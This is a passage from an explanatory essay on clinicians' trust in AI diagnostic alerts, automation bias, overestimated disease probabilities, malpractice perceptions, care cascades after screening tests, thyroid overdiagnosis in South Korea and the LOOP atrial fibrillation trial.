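Other experiments suggest that doctors trust AI too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion and disregard evidence against it. The best-known test of it in radiology is a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes the experiment in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category that the researchers had chosen but the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

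Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These large drops may not be entirely due to wrong suggestions lowering accuracy. Because the comparison is with right suggestions rather than with no suggestion, part of each drop may reflect how much the right ones helped.

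In a 2025 experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 brain scans, once with the AI's marks and once without. On some scans the AI had marked a harmless feature. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Each group had only three readers, so the pattern by experience is only suggestive. But mistaking a harmless feature for an aneurysm is the error most likely to start a care cascade, because a suspected aneurysm is hard to ignore.

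The 2026 review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that doctors have also followed wrong advice on difficult pathology slides, and on chest X-rays even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. The problem is not new. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease consultations, mentions a study of ECGs that computers misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received heart rhythm drugs or blood thinners they didn't need.

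### Too much trust and too little

Doctors seem to neglect AI in one experiment and defer to it in another partly because the experiments measure different things. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave the AI across all the X-rays. Experiments on automation bias concentrate on cases in which the AI is wrong. Even an ideal reader would do worse in those cases, because they would give some weight to an AI that is usually right. Dratsch's radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, so they had some reason to trust the eleventh. Showing that they trusted it too much would require knowing how much trust the AI's record justified.

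The form of the advice probably matters as well. CheXpert gave a probability, which leaves room for the radiologist's own view, while a suggested BI-RADS category is a complete answer that a tired or unsure reader can accept. A mark on a scan directs attention to one spot. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study of trainee radiologists, those who changed a classification after seeing the AI's output said that it had shown them something they had overlooked about as often as they said that they trusted it more than themselves. Looking again at an overlooked spot is good practice, not automation bias. It is more worrying that trainees who changed only their confidence gave trust in the AI as their main reason.

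In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation, people who were more confident in their own view gave less weight to the AI's. That makes sense only if the more confident people are also right more often. Agarwal and colleagues mention an analysis of their data in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy well gained more from the AI, while experience did not reliably predict who would gain. So experience may protect doctors against wrong advice without helping them use good advice.

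The experiments suggest that clinicians follow a score too closely when they are inexperienced, when the case is hard, or when the output is a finished answer, and too little when they already feel sure. They can also make both errors at once with an uncertain score, by giving it little weight but still treating it as new evidence of disease.

### Doctors who start from the wrong number

All of this assumes that the doctor's own estimate was reasonable before the AI's score arrived. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, found that it often isn't. They gave 553 US primary care practitioners, about half of them doctors still in training, short descriptions of patients and asked them to estimate the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel worked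 out the correct ranges from published research. The table gives the median estimates, with the correct figures in brackets.

| Condition and test | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Blocked blood flow to the heart, exercise stress test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.43–2.5%) |
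| Urinary infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.11%) |

Every median is too high. Morgan and colleagues trace most of the error to the starting estimates, which they checked by calculating the likelihood ratio implied by each practitioner's answers. For a positive urine culture, the median implied ratio was 9.0, the correct value, so the practitioners revised their estimates correctly but started from estimates that were wrong. For a positive stress test, the implied ratio was 21, while the evidence supports 2 to 2.7. For a negative mammogram, it was 1.0, so the typical practitioner did not lower their estimate at all after the result.

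A purely numerical question had similar results. If one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test catches every case but also flags 5% of healthy people, what is the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease? The correct answer is about 2%, but the median answer was 95%.

A doctor who overestimates how common a condition is will read too much into an AI alert, even if the alert is sound. In the clinic from the earlier example, where 2% of patients have a low ejection fraction, a flagged patient has an 11% chance of having the condition. A doctor who believes that 10% of such patients have it would put that chance at about 41%. Making the software more accurate would not correct this error, but showing the doctor a probability that already includes the right base rate might.

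It is less certain whether inflated estimates lead to needless treatment. David Larson of the American College of Radiology argued in AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says* that doctors may overestimate a probability and then correct for it when they decide what to do. He also said the survey did not ask about treatment decisions, but it did ask about some. After a positive stress test, 78% of practitioners said they would treat the patient for heart disease that was at most 11% likely, and 71% would prescribe antibiotics for a urinary infection at most 8.3% likely. For pneumonia, 73% would give antibiotics even after a negative X-ray. These do not look like the answers of people who correct their estimates, but they came from a survey, so Larson's point still stands for real patients.

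The pattern also appears outside the United States. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, a 2024 study of 414 family doctors in Istanbul, the median estimate of the probability of breast cancer before any test was 10%, when the true figure was 0.2%. Such overestimates may be fairly easy to correct, though. *Interpretation of results of PCR and B-D-glucan*, also from 2024, reports interviews with 25 intensive care doctors about a lung infection that affects people with weak immune systems. They overestimated its probability after a PCR test by a median of 22 percentage points. After the researchers showed them the real figures, their estimates were 3 points too low. The study was very small and doesn't show how long the correction lasted.

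### More tests after a correct diagnosis

In an experiment on strep throat, clinicians ordered more tests when the AI was more accurate, even though better accuracy should let them skip some. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked 121 US clinicians to diagnose patients from a photograph of the throat and a list of symptoms. The clinicians could then advise rest and simple remedies, prescribe antibiotics, or send the patient for a strep test, which for a remote patient means a trip to a clinic.

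The first four cases came with the Modified Centor score, a familiar checklist that estimates the chance of strep. The next four came with a positive or negative result from a mock AI that the researchers had programmed to be right every time. Each clinician also saw one of three kinds of supporting information: the AI's accuracy figures, a chart of the features behind its prediction, or similar throat images.

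With the AI, clinicians recognised about 60% of the strep cases, compared with 10% with the Centor score. They also recommended tests for more of the patients who did not have strep. The rate was 30% with the Centor score, 45% for clinicians who saw the AI's accuracy figures and 51% for those who saw its feature chart. It was 40% for those who saw similar images, which was not a statistically significant increase.

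The clinicians agreed with the AI more often than with the Centor score, but those who saw the accuracy figures or the feature chart rated the AI as less trustworthy. Ordering a test makes sense for a doctor who agrees with the AI but has doubts about it, since the doctor can then accept its answer without relying on it. If doctors generally treat unfamiliar software this way, a new AI may lead to more tests at first, even when it is right, and this effect may fade as they get used to it.

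Still, the experiment does not show that explanations cause extra testing. No group saw the AI without an explanation, and the differences between the three kinds of explanation were not significant. The Centor cases always came first and involved different patients. Each half included only two strep-free patients, so a single puzzling photograph could have shifted the results. The extra tests may also have been medically appropriate, since a throat swab is the normal way to tell strep from a virus and the clinicians could not have known that the AI was always right.

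There is no evidence that AI reduces unneeded follow-up in remote care. Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues (2026) reviewed six studies in *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, and none showed a fall in unnecessary referrals. In one, covering 461 urgent care visits, the AI was more likely than the physicians to recommend indicated tests and referrals, but the physicians were better at avoiding needless trips to the emergency department. That study compared recommendations, so it can't show how many extra visits the AI or the physicians would have caused.

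### What EAGLE's clinicians said about the emails

EAGLE's clinicians had to deal with alerts about their own patients, whereas a clinician in an experiment can ignore the AI without consequence. *Clinical trial design data for electrocardiogram artificial intelligence-guided screening* (Yao, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) describes how the research team spent four months designing the report with doctors from several specialties. A negative result required no action and triggered no email.

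The reminder emails after a positive result were meant to keep busy clinicians from overlooking a treatable heart condition. But a clinician who didn't order the echocardiogram had to justify that decision or get more emails.

*Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* reports interviews with 29 of the clinicians, drawn from the five care teams that had followed the alerts most often and the five that had followed them least. Clinicians' opinions were divided, but the two groups of teams raised much the same themes. Some clinicians were grateful, including one who would have missed the diagnosis without the alert. Others found the repeated emails irritating and lost track of which alerts they had already dealt with.

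Timing was a common complaint. An alert that arrived during a visit was easy to act on, but many arrived when the patient was not there. One clinician said this meant an extra half-hour phone call in a day with no room for it. Some disliked the idea of phoning a patient who felt well to say that a computer suspected heart failure. Another clinician recalled that a normal scan was good news for the patient but had cost several thousand dollars. Several worried that scans for flagged patients would delay scans for people who needed them more urgently.

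The system also sent every alert to the patient's primary care clinician, even if someone else had ordered the ECG, so a clinician might get an alert about a patient already in hospital under a cardiologist's care. These clinicians felt caught between ignoring the alert and telling a colleague something the colleague already knew. An alert addressed to one named person gives that person a new responsibility, however likely or unlikely the alert is to be right.

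### What a jury might think

A doctor who dismisses an alert also leaves a record of doing so. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested how that might affect a lawsuit, and Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) summarises their study. More than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist being sued by the patient or family for missing either a brain bleed or a sign of lung cancer. The researchers varied what they told participants about an AI that had read the same scan, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

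In the brain bleed case, the radiologist missed the bleed in every version of the description. When the description did not mention AI, 56% of participants sided with the patient. That figure was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

Information about the AI's errors helped the radiologist. When participants learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third in the case where both the AI and the radiologist had missed the abnormality. Another group was told that half of the AI's positive results were false alarms, according to 2 Minute Medicine. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that such figures also made participants less likely to side against a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI. So a hospital that measures its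 software's positive predictive value is also collecting evidence that could help its doctors in court.

The order of reading also affects how jurors assign blame. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* covers a follow-up study from March 2026 in which nearly 300 mock jurors considered a brain bleed that the AI had flagged and the radiologist had missed. About 75% blamed a radiologist who had read the scan once, after the AI, compared with 53% for one who had read it twice, first without the AI's result and then with it. Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result should also make the radiologist's opinion more independent, though it takes more time.

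In an earlier experiment, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose patient came to harm after the doctor accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, summarize the US evidence as showing that lay jurors are more likely to blame doctors who reject the AI's advice. This conflicts with doctors' common worry that following an AI will get them into trouble.

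Mock jurors who answer a question about a short description differ greatly from a real jury, which hears experts and discusses the case. Bernstein's participants also judged only cases in which the radiologist had missed something. In the clinic where 11% of flags are right, a doctor who dismissed nine alerts would be correct about eight of them, and only the one mistaken dismissal would be likely to reach a court. A needless echocardiogram seldom leads to a lawsuit, so fear of liability pushes doctors mostly towards more testing.

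How strongly doctors feel that push is less clear. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that nothing was there. The researchers had considered whether the radiologists were protecting themselves by raising estimates to match the AI's but never lowering them, and this result did not fit that explanation. But no patient in the experiment could have sued, so the radiologists may have had less reason to protect themselves than they would in practice.

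### Alerts that lead to nothing

Despite the emails and reminders to doctors, only about half of the flagged patients in EAGLE's alert group had an echocardiogram. One possible reason is "algorithmic aversion", in which people reject a computer's information. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement from five professional societies, warns of both this and automation bias.

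Another possible reason is alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing alerts after getting too many that don't matter. One EAGLE clinician received alerts about patients already known to have heart disease, and said that after the first couple, "I started almost disregarding." Another got an alert for a patient with end-stage liver failure and immediately doubted it was useful.

Clinicians in EAGLE received few alerts, so too many alerts can't be the whole explanation. The clinician with the liver patient had received only three, and some clinicians were disappointed to get so few. Clinicians seem to have lost interest after just two or three alerts because they learned nothing useful from them.

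A clinician's first few alerts can all be false positives even if the system is good. In EAGLE, 22% of the flagged patients who were scanned had a low ejection fraction. At that rate, a clinician who scans the first five flagged patients has a 29% chance of getting five normal results. At a positive predictive value of 11%, the chance is 56%. Many clinicians would conclude from five normal scans that the software doesn't work, and would stop ordering scans for the patients it flags.

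A hospital's count of alerts that led to no scan therefore mixes good decisions with bad ones. A clinician who spares a dying patient the scan, or doesn't repeat one that a cardiologist has just done, is using good judgement, but one who deletes an email because the last two were useless is not. EAGLE asked clinicians to give a reason, and although they found the reminders annoying, their answers are one of the few ways to tell these cases apart.

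## How one follow-up test leads to more

A care cascade can stop after one echocardiogram or continue through many more tests and visits. How much care one alert leads to depends on how often each result prompts another step.

### The expected length of a cascade

Mathematicians call this kind of chain a branching process, and they use the same model for epidemics, in which each infected person infects some number of others. Let r be the average number of further steps that each step prompts. Many results prompt nothing, and a few prompt two steps at once, as when an echocardiogram shows both a leaky valve and a widened aorta. The first step leads to r more on average, those lead to r × r, and so on. As long as r is below 1, the expected total, including the first step, is

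1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

The average cascade has two steps when r is 0.5, five when r is 0.8 and ten when r is 0.9. Small changes in r therefore matter most when r is high. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the average cascade, while lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 only shortens it from 1.25 steps to 1.11. If r reached 1, the formula would give no finite average. Real cascades still end, because the patient eventually gets a clear answer or refuses further tests.

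The length of cascades also varies widely around the average. Suppose r is 0.5 and no result prompts more than one further step. Half of all cascades then stop after the first step, but one in 16 runs to five or more. A doctor would mostly see short, harmless episodes and occasionally a very long one.

The expected follow-up per person tested is the chance that the test sets off a cascade multiplied by the cascade's length. If 10% of tests set off a cascade and r is 0.5, then 100 tests lead to 20 further steps. This calculation assumes that r is the same for every patient and at every step, which is too simple.

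### ECGs before cataract surgery

Cataract surgery replaces the cloudy lens of an eye and carries little risk for the heart. Good evidence shows that routine tests beforehand don't make it safer, but some doctors still order an ECG. *Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram* (Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues, 2019) examines what these unneeded ECGs lead to. The researchers used insurance claims from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, to identify 110,183 patients aged 66 or over who had the surgery and had no known heart disease. Of these, 12,408 had an ECG first. The researchers looked for heart-related tests, treatments, specialist visits, hospital stays and new diagnoses in the 90 days after the ECG.

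Of the patients who had an ECG, 1,978 (15.9%) had at least one event that could have been part of a cascade. The table shows how many had more events, and how many would have if the chance of another event had stayed the same throughout.

| Number of events | Patients with at least this many | Share who had another | Patients expected at a constant 56.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,978 | 56.5% | 1,978 |
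| 2 | 1,117 | 62% | 1,117 |
| 3 | 696 | 71% | 631 |
| 4 | 495 | not reported | 356 |

The chance of another event rose at each step, so long cascades were more common than the simple model predicts. This may be because doctors become more committed to finding an answer the longer they search, but the same pattern can appear even if each patient's chance stays the same throughout.

Suppose 1,000 patients have a first event. Half are fairly healthy and have a 40% chance of another event each time, while the other half are sicker and have an 80% chance. Then 600 patients (60%) have a second event, 400 of those (67%) have a third, and 288 of those (72%) have a fourth. The overall percentage climbs because the healthier patients tend to drop out earlier, so the sicker patients go from half of the group at the first event to eight-ninths of it by the fourth.

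In the cataract study, each additional chronic condition raised the odds of a cascade by 18%, and patients aged 75 to 84 had 42% higher odds than those aged 66 to 74. These figures are for having at least one event, but sicker patients are probably also more likely to have another. The odds were also 26% higher when a heart specialist rather than a primary care doctor performed the ECG, and slightly higher in areas with more cardiologists.

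Another weakness of claims data is that they list services without showing which one led to which. If a patient sees a cardiologist and has an ECG and an echocardiogram at the same visit, the count goes up by three, although the referral may have been the only real decision. The percentages in the table are therefore at best a rough guide to r.

### Events that would have happened anyway

People in their seventies have heart tests for many reasons, so some of these events had nothing to do with the ECG. To find out how many, Ganguli and colleagues compared the ECG group with 97,775 patients who had cataract surgery without any heart test beforehand. The ECG group had 50.4 events per 100 patients, and the comparison group had 37.0. After adjusting for age, other illnesses and similar factors, they attributed 10.9 events per 100 patients to the ECG, which means roughly four in five of the events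 that followed an ECG would probably have happened without it.

The excess fell to 5.1 events per 100 in a stricter analysis that left out heart tests done between the ECG and the operation, because doctors may have ordered these as further routine preparation. This lower figure deserves at least as much attention as the higher one, because the comparison group by definition had no heart tests before surgery, and counting them in the ECG group exaggerates the difference.

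Most of the extra events were tests, including 2.9 echocardiograms and 2.0 stress tests per 100 patients. Invasive procedures were rare, with about one extra heart catheterization for every 670 ECGs. Yet the estimated cost was up to $565 per patient, about ten times the price of the ECG. This is more than $5,000 per extra event, far more than an echocardiogram costs, so a few hospital stays or procedures probably account for most of the cost.

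Alternatively, the ECG group may have been sicker in ways that the claims don't record and that adjustment therefore can't correct for. Some doctors may have ordered the ECG because they were already worried about the patient's heart. Total Medicare spending was $1,707 higher per patient in the ECG group. That difference is three times the cost of the heart-related events, which suggests that the groups differed from the start.

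A second Medicare study shows how much the cost depends on the patients and on what researchers count. In *Assessment of Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Routine Testing*, Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues (2020) examined routine tests at the annual check-ups of 75,275 healthy older people. An ECG led to 6.1 extra events per 100 patients, which is within the range found in the cataract study, but these events cost less than $10 per patient, excluding hospital stays. Routine urine tests led to 5.4 extra events per 100 patients, and thyroid blood tests led to none.

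In *Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades Following Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram* (2023), Pickering, Zhao and colleagues found a different mix of follow-up care in the US Veterans Health Administration. They studied 635,824 veterans who had low-risk procedures, 7.8% of whom had an ECG beforehand. Those who had the ECG received 52.4 more follow-up services per 100 patients than those who did not, and their care cost $138 more per patient. For unneeded chest X-rays, the figures were 61.9 services and $152. Most of the extra services were repeat tests, scans and visits, and few were invasive.

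The veterans' ECGs led to about five times as many extra services as the ECGs in the cataract study, at about a quarter of the cost. The two teams probably counted different services as part of a cascade, so neither number is a reliable estimate of the rate for ECGs in general. But they agree that a typical cascade is a series of minor steps.

### From ordinary ECGs to AI alerts

These studies covered ordinary ECGs that the patients did not need, without AI alerts, and any cascade began with whatever a doctor found odd in the tracing. An AI-ECG alert names one suspected condition, usually comes with one recommended test, and selects patients who are more likely than average to have that condition. The 15.9% figure therefore doesn't apply to AI alerts, and researchers need trials to learn how often these alerts lead to the first step of a cascade.

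The later steps probably carry over better. A cardiologist who sees a widened aorta on an echocardiogram will order much the same follow-up whether a doctor or software prompted the scan. In the clinic from the earlier example, where 2% of patients have a low ejection fraction, the software flags 154 of every 1,000 patients. If doctors scan half of them, the 77 echocardiograms and the steps that follow total 154 when r is 0.5 and 385 when r is 0.8. The software is equally accurate in both cases, so its sensitivity and specificity can't be used to predict which total a hospital will get.

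Measuring how many tests an alert causes also requires a comparison group of similar patients whose doctors received no alert. Flagged patients are sicker on average than unflagged ones and would have more tests even if nobody saw the alert. A hospital that counts every test after an alert will therefore attribute to the software some care that patients would have received anyway.

### What internists say about cascades

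Claims show which services patients received but not whether those services helped. In their 2019 national survey, Ganguli and colleagues asked 376 US internists about cascades that began with an incidental finding. Almost all had seen one. About 91% had seen at least one cascade that uncovered something important and treatable. For 65% this included a chronic condition, for 59% a cancer and for 37% an acute problem. About 94% had seen a cascade that found nothing important and treatable.

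These percentages look balanced because they count every doctor who had ever seen each outcome, however rarely. About 31% of the internists saw a fruitless cascade at least once a month, compared with 15% who saw a useful one that often. The cardiologist John Mandrola and the physician Daniel Morgan made a similar point in a commentary quoted in MDLinx's *99% of doctors have faced this diagnostic dilemma*. They wrote that a vague ECG finding is more likely to lead to needless heart tests, but that following it up "sometimes finds a left main coronary lesion", a dangerous narrowing in one of the heart's main arteries.

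Most of the internists had seen cascades harm patients. About 68% reported psychological harm, 58% financial burden and 16% physical harm. Cascades had also harmed many of the internists, mainly through wasted time, frustration and anxiety. When the internists described their most recent cascade, they reported harm to the patient or themselves in 87% of the cascades that found nothing important and even in 82% of those that did.

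The internists' reasons for following up the most recent finding help explain why r can be high. The most common reason was that the finding seemed clinically important (59%), but 44% were following the norms of their practice or community, 31% worried about being sued, and 20% said the patient had asked for it. More than half knew of no guideline for the finding. Norms and fear of lawsuits can keep a cascade going even when the finding is probably harmless. A third of the internists also said the initial test may not have been appropriate.

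The outcome of a cascade can change what a doctor orders later. About a third of the internists said that a cascade with an important result had made them more likely to order the initial test in future. Among those who had been through a fruitless cascade, 31% said it had made them less likely to do so. Since fruitless cascades are more common, experience should reduce testing overall. But Ganguli and colleagues point out that doctors may remember dramatic cases better. An early cancer, for example, is easier to remember than yet another normal stress test. Also, only 45% of the doctors surveyed responded, and they may have had stronger feelings about cascades than those who didn't.

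Some of the lucky finds may have been overdiagnosis. A doctor who finds a small cancer and sees the patient healthy five years later will naturally count it as a success, even if the cancer would never have caused trouble. Doctors' experience is therefore a poor guide to how common overdiagnosis is.

### How researchers estimate overdiagnosis

Once a surgeon has removed a small tumour, nobody can find out what it would have done. Even in hindsight, a patient who was overdiagnosed and didn't need the operation usually looks the same as one it cured. Leaving the tumour alone settles the question only when the patient dies of something else, because until then it could still start to grow.

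Researchers compare how often people in a population are diagnosed with a disease with how often they die of it. If a cancer is becoming more common and is as dangerous as before, deaths should rise too, after a delay. If doctors are catching dangerous cancers earlier and curing them, deaths should fall. When diagnoses climb steeply and deaths stay flat, the simplest explanation is that most of the extra cancers would never have killed anyone. Better treatment could also offset the deaths from a real increase in the disease, but this explanation becomes less plausible the more steeply diagnoses rise.

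Estimates of overdiagnosis for the same disease can differ widely, partly because of timing. Screening finds some cancers years before they would have caused symptoms. These diagnoses aren't unnecessary, and they raise the number of cases now but lower it later. Only the excess that remains after many years is overdiagnosis, so a study that stops too soon will overestimate it. Estimates based only on deaths can also be too high, because death rates don't include tumours that would have caused symptoms without killing the patient.

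Estimates of overdiagnosis also vary because researchers divide by different totals. Suppose they follow 10,000 screened and 10,000 unscreened people for life and find 150 cancers in the first group and 100 in the second. The screened group has 50 overdiagnosed patients. Researchers could correctly report this as 50% of the cancers expected without screening, 33% of all cancers in the screened group, or 0.5% of the people screened. If screening itself found only 80 of the 150 cancers, they could also report it as 63% of the cancers found by screening.

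### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea started a national cancer screening programme in 1999. It did not include thyroid cancer, but clinics offered a cheap ultrasound scan of the neck as an extra. Women often had one when they went for breast cancer screening, according to *Role of breast cancer screening in the overdiagnosis of thyroid cancer*, so one test led to another before anyone had found anything wrong.

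By 2011, the rate of thyroid cancer diagnosis was 15 times the 1993 rate, according to *Nationwide cohort study on the epidemiology and survival outcomes of thyroid cancer*. *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* reports that it rose from 46.6 per 100,000 people in 2006 to 115.0 in 2012, while the death rate barely changed. Tumours smaller than a centimetre made up 6% of the total in 1962 and 43% in 2009, according to *A qualitative study of women's views on overdiagnosis and screening*. Within the country, regions with more thyroid screening had more diagnoses, while mortality stayed low and unchanged, according to a study by Ahn and colleagues described in *A decade of thyroidology*.

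The strongest evidence came when the scanning slowed down. In 2014, doctors' overdiagnosis became a subject of public debate, and a government-led task force advised against routine thyroid ultrasound for healthy people. By 2015 the rate of diagnosis had fallen to 63.5 per 100,000, down 45% in three years. A real epidemic probably would not shrink that fast because doctors were looking for it less.

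Richer Koreans had more thyroid screening, more thyroid cancer diagnoses and more complications from surgery, but poorer Koreans were more likely to die of the disease. For lung cancer and stroke, which the researchers used for comparison, richer people had fewer cases and fewer deaths. This difference suggests that thyroid cancer diagnoses depended largely on who could get an ultrasound.

The consequences for patients were often permanent. In *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) followed 434,228 people diagnosed with thyroid cancer between 2005 and 2018. Surgeons removed the whole thyroid in two-thirds of them, and 92% received thyroid hormone tablets for more than 90 days.

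Kim and colleagues worry that the drop in diagnoses may mean doctors are now missing some dangerous cancers until it is too late. The death rate from thyroid cancer was 0.76 per 1,000 patients per year among those diagnosed in 2013 and 2.70 among those diagnosed in 2018.

Part of this increase arises because harmless cancers add patients to the total without adding deaths. When doctors stop finding them, the death rate per patient rises even if the same people die. In the data from Kim and colleagues, diagnoses fell from 91.9 to 50.6 per 100,000 between 2012 and 2015, which alone would multiply the death rate per patient by about 1.8. The actual increase was about 3.6-fold. Short follow-up may explain some of the rest. The records ended in 2019, so patients diagnosed in 2018 were followed for two years at most, and people whose cancer is already advanced at diagnosis tend to die early.

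Missed cancers remain a possible explanation, but they should eventually raise the population's death rate from thyroid cancer, and earlier studies cited by Kim and colleagues found that this rate was still falling after 2014. In the United States, researchers found that thyroid cancer deaths kept rising after diagnoses began to decline, so part of the earlier increase in diagnoses there may have reflected a real increase in cancer. The review *Beyond Overdiagnosis* notes that no randomized trial has confirmed that thyroid screening works. Without one, it is hard to say how many Korean lives the scans saved, if any.

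### The LOOP trial

A randomized trial can avoid most of these problems because it assigns the extra testing at random. The Danish LOOP trial did this for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can let blood clots form in the heart and travel to the brain. Anticoagulants (blood thinners) prevent many of the resulting strokes but make bleeding more likely. Many people with the condition have no symptoms, so it seemed reasonable to look for it before a first stroke.

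In *Implantable loop recorder detection of atrial fibrillation to prevent stroke*, Svendsen, Diederichsen and colleagues (2021) studied 6,004 people aged 70 to 90 with at least one other risk factor for stroke. They randomly assigned a quarter to be offered a small monitor under the skin that continuously records heart rhythm, and the rest to usual care. They recommended an anticoagulant if the monitor detected an episode of atrial fibrillation lasting six minutes or more. The table gives the results per 1,000 people after a median of a little over five years. The figures on slow heart rhythms, pacemakers and fainting come from a later analysis, *Prevalence and Prognostic Significance of Bradyarrhythmias in Patients Screened for Atrial Fibrillation* (Diederichsen, Xing and colleagues, 2023).

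| Outcome per 1,000 people | Monitor | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of atrial fibrillation | 318 | 122 |
| Started an anticoagulant | 296 | 131 |
| Stroke or a clot in another artery | 45 | 56 |
| Major bleeding | 43 | 35 |
| Death from any cause | 112 | 113 |
| Diagnosis of a slow heart rhythm | 208 | 38 |
| Received a pacemaker | 45 | 29 |
| Fainting | 22 | 27 |

In LOOP, monitoring led to far more diagnoses and treatment, but the differences in stroke and bleeding could both be due to chance. The stroke rate was 20% lower in the monitored group, with a plausible range from 39% lower to 5% higher, so monitoring may have a worthwhile benefit or none.

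The usual-care group shows how many diagnoses doctors would have made without the monitor, which the Korean data could not show directly. Of the 318 diagnoses per 1,000 monitored people, 196, or 62%, were extra. This is an upper limit on overdiagnosis over those five years, because some of the extra cases would have been diagnosed later and treatment may have prevented a stroke in others.

Svendsen and colleagues suggest several reasons the trial may have missed a real benefit. They had designed it to detect a 35% reduction in strokes, so a smaller one could easily fall short of statistical significance. Doctors also found about four times as much atrial fibrillation under usual care as the researchers had expected, which narrowed the gap between the groups. The stroke rates seemed to separate only after two or three years. When the researchers stopped counting people who had given up monitoring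 early, the reduction grew to 30% and became significant, but that analysis loses some of the protection of randomization.

The six-minute rule may have mattered most. Earlier studies linked stroke risk mainly to long episodes, in one study those lasting nearly a day. A monitor that detects a six-minute episode has correctly found atrial fibrillation, but the patient may benefit little from a blood thinner. Even a well-calibrated probability of atrial fibrillation doesn't measure that benefit.

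Finding slow heart rhythms set off a separate cascade, though nobody had implanted the monitors to look for them. In the monitored group, 80% of the people with a slow rhythm felt no symptoms. Monitoring still led to about 15 extra pacemakers per 1,000 people, with no clear change in fainting or sudden death. Because the monitors were assigned at random, the difference cannot be due to one group being sicker, as it might be in the cataract study.

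Doctors responded very differently to the two kinds of finding. For every 100 extra diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, about 84 more people started an anticoagulant, whereas only about nine more received a pacemaker for every 100 extra diagnoses of a slow rhythm. Implanting a device is a bigger step than prescribing a tablet, which surely explains part of the gap. But the trial also recommended anticoagulants, while it left slow rhythms to each patient's own doctor. An AI alert that names the next test is more like the anticoagulant recommendation, so it may lead to more follow-up than the same finding would without a recommendation.

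### The case for early detection

The poor results in South Korea and LOOP came from particular kinds of testing, and other kinds have done better. *Epidemiological evidences on overdiagnosis of prostate and kidney cancers in Korean* describes the usual view that cancer screening lowers deaths and inevitably causes some overdiagnosis. Anyone who accepts this view has to decide how many needless diagnoses to accept for each death prevented, much as a doctor setting a threshold has to decide how many needless scans to accept.

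The evidence on atrial fibrillation screening has also become more favourable since LOOP. Langén, Winstén and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical outcomes of atrial fibrillation screening*, identified seven randomized trials with 76,458 participants and noted that none had shown a significant reduction in strokes by itself. But an effect too small to detect in each trial can become detectable when researchers combine them. *Atrial fibrillation screening for stroke prevention* pooled six trials, including LOOP, and found a 7% lower rate of stroke with screening (plausible range 1% to 13%).

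A 7% reduction may understate what screening does for the people who take part. In STROKESTOP I and II, two large Swedish trials in the pooled analysis, only about half of those invited for screening came. In STROKESTOP I, there was about one fewer stroke per 1,000 people invited per year. If the people who stayed away had the same risk of stroke and got no benefit, the effect on those who came would be about twice as large. But people who accept an invitation are often healthier than those who don't, so the true figure is uncertain.

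Less intensive screening may even work better. *Opportunistic and systematic screening for atrial fibrillation in adults* reports that STROKESTOP, which used occasional short ECGs, found new atrial fibrillation in 3.0% of the people screened. That is about a tenth of the share that LOOP found with continuous monitoring. An occasional ECG mostly catches atrial fibrillation that is present much of the time, which is probably the kind most likely to cause a stroke. A single ECG read by AI might have the same advantage if the AI picks out people with frequent or long episodes, but not if it is so sensitive that it also flags people who would only ever have a few minutes of irregular rhythm.

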